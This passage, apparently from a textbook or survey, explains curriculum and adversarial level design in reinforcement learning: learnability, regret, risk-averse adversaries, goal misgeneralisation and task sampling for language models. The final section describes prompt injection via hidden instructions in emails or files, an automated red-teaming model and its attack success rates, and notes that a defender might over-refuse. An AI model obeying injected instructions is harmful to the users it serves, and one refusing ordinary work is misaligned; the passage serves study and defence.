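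For tasks that end in success or failure, Rutherford and colleagues propose a simpler score called learnability, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate in the level. This is the variance of the outcome, and they interpret it as the chance of a useful success, $p$, times the room for improvement, $1-p$. The table compares learnability with regret in a solvable level where a success earns 1.

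| Success rate $p$ | Learnability $p(1-p)$ | Regret $1-p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Regret and learnability are both zero for a level the agent has mastered. They differ most for a solvable level that the agent always fails, which has the highest regret but no learnability. Both are also zero for an impossible level, but calculating regret, unlike learnability, requires knowing that the level is impossible.

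The Sampling for Learnability method has the agent attempt 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. It then trains the agent for 50 updates on an equal mix of these and new random levels, and repeats the search. These are the default settings, and some tasks use different ones.

To measure robustness, they generated 10,000 random solvable levels, found the small share on which each agent did worst, and tested the agent again on those. The second test is needed because an agent can do badly on a level in the first test through bad luck. In every task where they ran this test, agents trained using learnability did better on their worst levels than agents trained using random levels or replay. In the single-robot task, average performance over all levels was similar for every method, so the gain was mainly on the hard levels.

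Another comparison separates regret itself from estimates of it. For the single robot, the researchers could test which levels were solvable, so they also trained an agent on the solvable levels with the highest values of $1-p$. This agent performed as well as the one trained on learnability. When they used the same score to choose from all levels, it favoured impossible ones and the agent did poorly. Earlier methods therefore seem to do worse on this task because they estimate regret poorly, not because regret is the wrong goal.

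Learnability has its own drawbacks. The extra attempts take time, although little with a fast simulator, and the formula applies only when each attempt is scored as a success or a failure. Rare successes are also easy to miss. If the agent solves a level 5% of the time and makes ten attempts, it has a 60% chance of failing them all, and the level then looks the same as an impossible one.

An agent with a high score may also be unable to improve. Suppose the goal is behind one of two identical doors, and opening the wrong one ends the attempt. An agent that guesses has a success rate of 0.5 and the maximum learnability of 0.25, but it can succeed more often when the goal is on the left only by succeeding less often when the goal is on the right. Regret has the same problem here, because it compares the agent with one that happens to open the correct door.

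### Variance within a level and between levels

Although learnability is a variance, it rewards almost the opposite of what EERM's generators seek. Learnability is the variance between repeated attempts at one level, whereas EERM's reward is the variance between the average results in different environments. If an agent's success rates in $K$ levels are $p_1,\dots,p_K$, with an average of $\bar p$, then

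$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\frac1K\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)+\frac1K\sum_i(p_i-\bar p)^2.$$

The first sum is the average learnability and the second is the variance between levels. For a given average success rate, their total is fixed, so raising one lowers the other.

Suppose an agent averages a 50% success rate across two levels. If it solves each level half the time, the average learnability is 0.25 and the variance between levels is zero. If it always solves one and never solves the other, the average learnability is zero and the variance between levels is 0.25. Sampling for Learnability would select the first pair, and generators with EERM's reward would select the second.

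The two rewards suit different aims. Levels that the agent solves half the time give it both successes and failures to learn from. A pair of solvable levels with very different results may reveal that the agent depends on something present in only one of them.

### Disagreement between value estimates

A third kind of variance measures how much several estimates of the same return disagree. *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Seita and colleagues, 2019) used it to train a driver in a racing simulator. The driver and an adversary take turns controlling the car for several steps at a time. The adversary steers the car into positions from which the driver has to recover, rather than building a new track.

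Each of the two has a network with $k$ output branches, trained on different random samples of its experience. Every branch estimates the value $Q$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$, meaning the return that should follow. The driver and the adversary, labelled $P$ and $A$, choose actions by the adjusted values

$$\hat Q_P=Q_P-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_k[Q_P^k],\qquad \hat Q_A=Q_A+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_k[Q_A^k].$$

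The adversary's $Q_A$ is higher when the driver's return is lower, so the adversary is rewarded for bringing about the worst case for the driver. It also prefers actions whose consequences its own branches disagree about, whereas the driver avoids actions its own branches disagree about.

For example, suppose the driver has three branches. They all value braking at 1, but they value overtaking at 2, 2 and −0.4. Overtaking has the higher average, 1.2, but also a variance of 1.28. With $\lambda=0.5$, its adjusted value is 0.56, while braking stays at 1 because the branches agree on it, so the driver brakes.

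Disagreement between branches is only an indirect measure of danger. Their estimates can differ for a harmless action that the driver has rarely tried, and can match for one that reliably causes a crash. Pan and colleagues also made the reward asymmetric, with small gains for good driving and a loss of 2.5 for a crash or for getting stuck. They had to train the driver alone first, because it never earned any reward if the adversary was present from the start. They report that the risk-averse driver crashed substantially less often than drivers trained without an adversary. That comparison cannot separate the effect of the adversary from that of the variance term.

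A more recent method, RACER, treats disagreement between value estimates as an error to remove. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train simulated robots. The underlying algorithm has two value networks and uses the lower of their estimates to avoid overestimating. If the estimates are 10 and 4, it uses 4, although their average is 7. An adversary's disturbances make such gaps larger, so the robot learns from values that are too low. RACER adds a penalty proportional to the squared gap between the estimates, scaled by their typical size.

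RACER also changes the adversary's reward. An adversary that only minimises the return tends to keep a walking robot on the ground, where it learns little about walking. RACER's adversary instead receives

$$r_a=-(r_p+R(s)),$$

where $r_p$ is the robot's reward and $R(s)$ measures how far the robot is past certain danger thresholds, such as a minimum torso height. Suppose the robot's reward is 0.2. While it is upright, $R(s)$ is zero and the adversary receives −0.2. If it has fallen and $R(s)=0.5$, the adversary receives −0.7 for the same robot reward, so it gains less by keeping the robot down.

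On a simulated running task with five training runs per method, weakening the attacks when the robot was in danger gave substantially higher returns than attacking without regard to danger. Strengthening the attacks at those moments made training unstable. Like regret, this reward steers the adversary away from situations where the agent has nothing to learn, but a researcher has to list the dangerous states in advance.

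### Pursuing the wrong goal

An agent can act competently in a new environment but pursue the wrong goal, a failure researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) gives the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. In nearly all the training mazes the cheese is in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" earns almost the same return as "go to the cheese". If the mouse learns the first goal, it will run skilfully to an empty corner when the cheese is somewhere else. The corner is like a spurious feature, except that it misleads the agent about what to pursue.

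The paper compares standard training, which maximises the average return over a fixed distribution of levels, with minimax regret training, which minimises regret on the levels where it is highest. Real training never finds the exact optimum, so both theorems concern policies within some small $\varepsilon$ of it. Returns lie between 0 and 1.

The first theorem is about standard training. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels in which pursuing the wrong goal can reduce the return by more than $C$, and let $\beta$ be the share of such levels in deployment. In the remaining levels, the best policies for the wrong goal are also best for the right one. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, some policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return in training, pursues the wrong goal perfectly in deployment, and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best return there.

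Suppose that the cheese is away from the corner in one training maze in 1,000 and in every deployment maze, and that $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $C=0.9$. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average in training, which is well within the tolerance, but more than 0.9 in deployment.

The second theorem shows that no policy within $\varepsilon$ of minimax regret can behave this way. If the mouse ignores the cheese, an adversary can always place the cheese away from the corner, which raises the regret to about 0.9 however rare such mazes were before. A policy that sees the whole maze can in principle have zero regret in every maze, so a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in each one. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the loss in deployment is at most 0.01.

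The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The generator must be able to build levels in which the two goals differ, and deployment levels must come from the same set.
- The reward must be correct in those levels, even though they are rare and a designer may not have thought about them.
- The adversary must find the levels with the most regret. If it falls short, the bound weakens in proportion.
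- If the agent sees only part of the level, some regret may be unavoidable, and the bound has to allow for it.

The first theorem proves that a policy with the wrong goal can pass as nearly optimal, but it does not show how often training produces such a policy.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents in randomly generated grid worlds. Agents trained on random levels pursued the wrong goal after the shift, and those trained with regret-based methods did so less. The more advanced regret-based methods did better than the earlier ones but still failed in some cases. These failures are not surprising given how poorly regret estimates performed in the tests by Rutherford and colleagues. They do not contradict the theorem, which assumes a much better adversary.

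Suppose the mouse always finds cheese in the corner and never finds it elsewhere. Its success rate is then 1 in the first kind of maze and 0 in the second, so both have zero learnability and Sampling for Learnability would not prefer the mazes that expose the mistake. If the mouse came across the cheese by accident 10% of the time in the second kind, those mazes would have a learnability of 0.09 and the method would start to select them. The variance between levels is highest when half the mazes are of each kind, so generators with EERM's reward would find the problem, but mazes with the cheese walled off would raise the variance just as much. An adversary that minimises the return has the same weakness. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training against such an adversary can still produce an agent with the wrong goal if some levels offer a low return even to the best policy.

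### Language-model agents

Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve language models, for instance on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Each problem, or prompt, acts as a level. Generating long answers takes a lot of computation, so letting the model attempt thousands of prompts just to find the useful ones is wasteful.

*Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (Wen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts how well the agent will do on each task in a pool of existing candidates, using a second, smaller model that learns from earlier attempts. The agent trains only on the selected tasks, and the method does not create new ones.

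The selection rule depends on the use. For robots and other control tasks, the method chooses tasks with nearly the highest predicted risk, so it pursues the worst case. For prompts, it chooses those with a predicted success rate close to a target, usually about 0.5. With a target of exactly 0.5, this gives the same ranking as learnability, because

$$p(1-p)=\tfrac14-(p-\tfrac12)^2.$$

Wen and colleagues propose a predictor that learns from the sequence of recent results to forecast the next one. Older predictors rely on attempts the model made before its latest update, and the update can change the order of the tasks. If the success rates on two prompts rise from 45% and 30% to 70% and 50%, the first prompt was closer to the target before the update and the second is closer after it. Wen and colleagues prove that the error bound for older predictors includes a term proportional to the size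 of the learning step, and that more data cannot remove this term. They report that their predictor estimates difficulty more reliably and improves results both in control tasks and in training language models.

An adversary can also search for inputs that make a language model do something harmful. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, OpenAI trained an internal model, GPT-Red, to find security flaws in its GPT models. One such flaw is vulnerability to prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in an email, website or file that the model reads while working for a user. GPT-Red attacks while other models learn to block it, and both sides improve. The article describes this as self-play, but it does not give GPT-Red's exact reward or suggest that the reward is a variance or aims at intermediate difficulty.

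Impossible levels are probably a less serious problem in this setting, because a model can in principle ignore any hidden instruction and still do what the user asked. If perfect behaviour is possible in every test, the best achievable return is the same everywhere, so minimising the return is equivalent to maximising regret. However, a defender could become safe by refusing too much, so its performance on ordinary tasks matters as well.

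OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. The company used the results in training, and it says that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on direct prompt injections one-sixth as often as its best model of four months earlier, with no loss of general performance. About 3.8% of a stronger set of attacks still succeeded. If attempts were independent, someone who made 100 would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.
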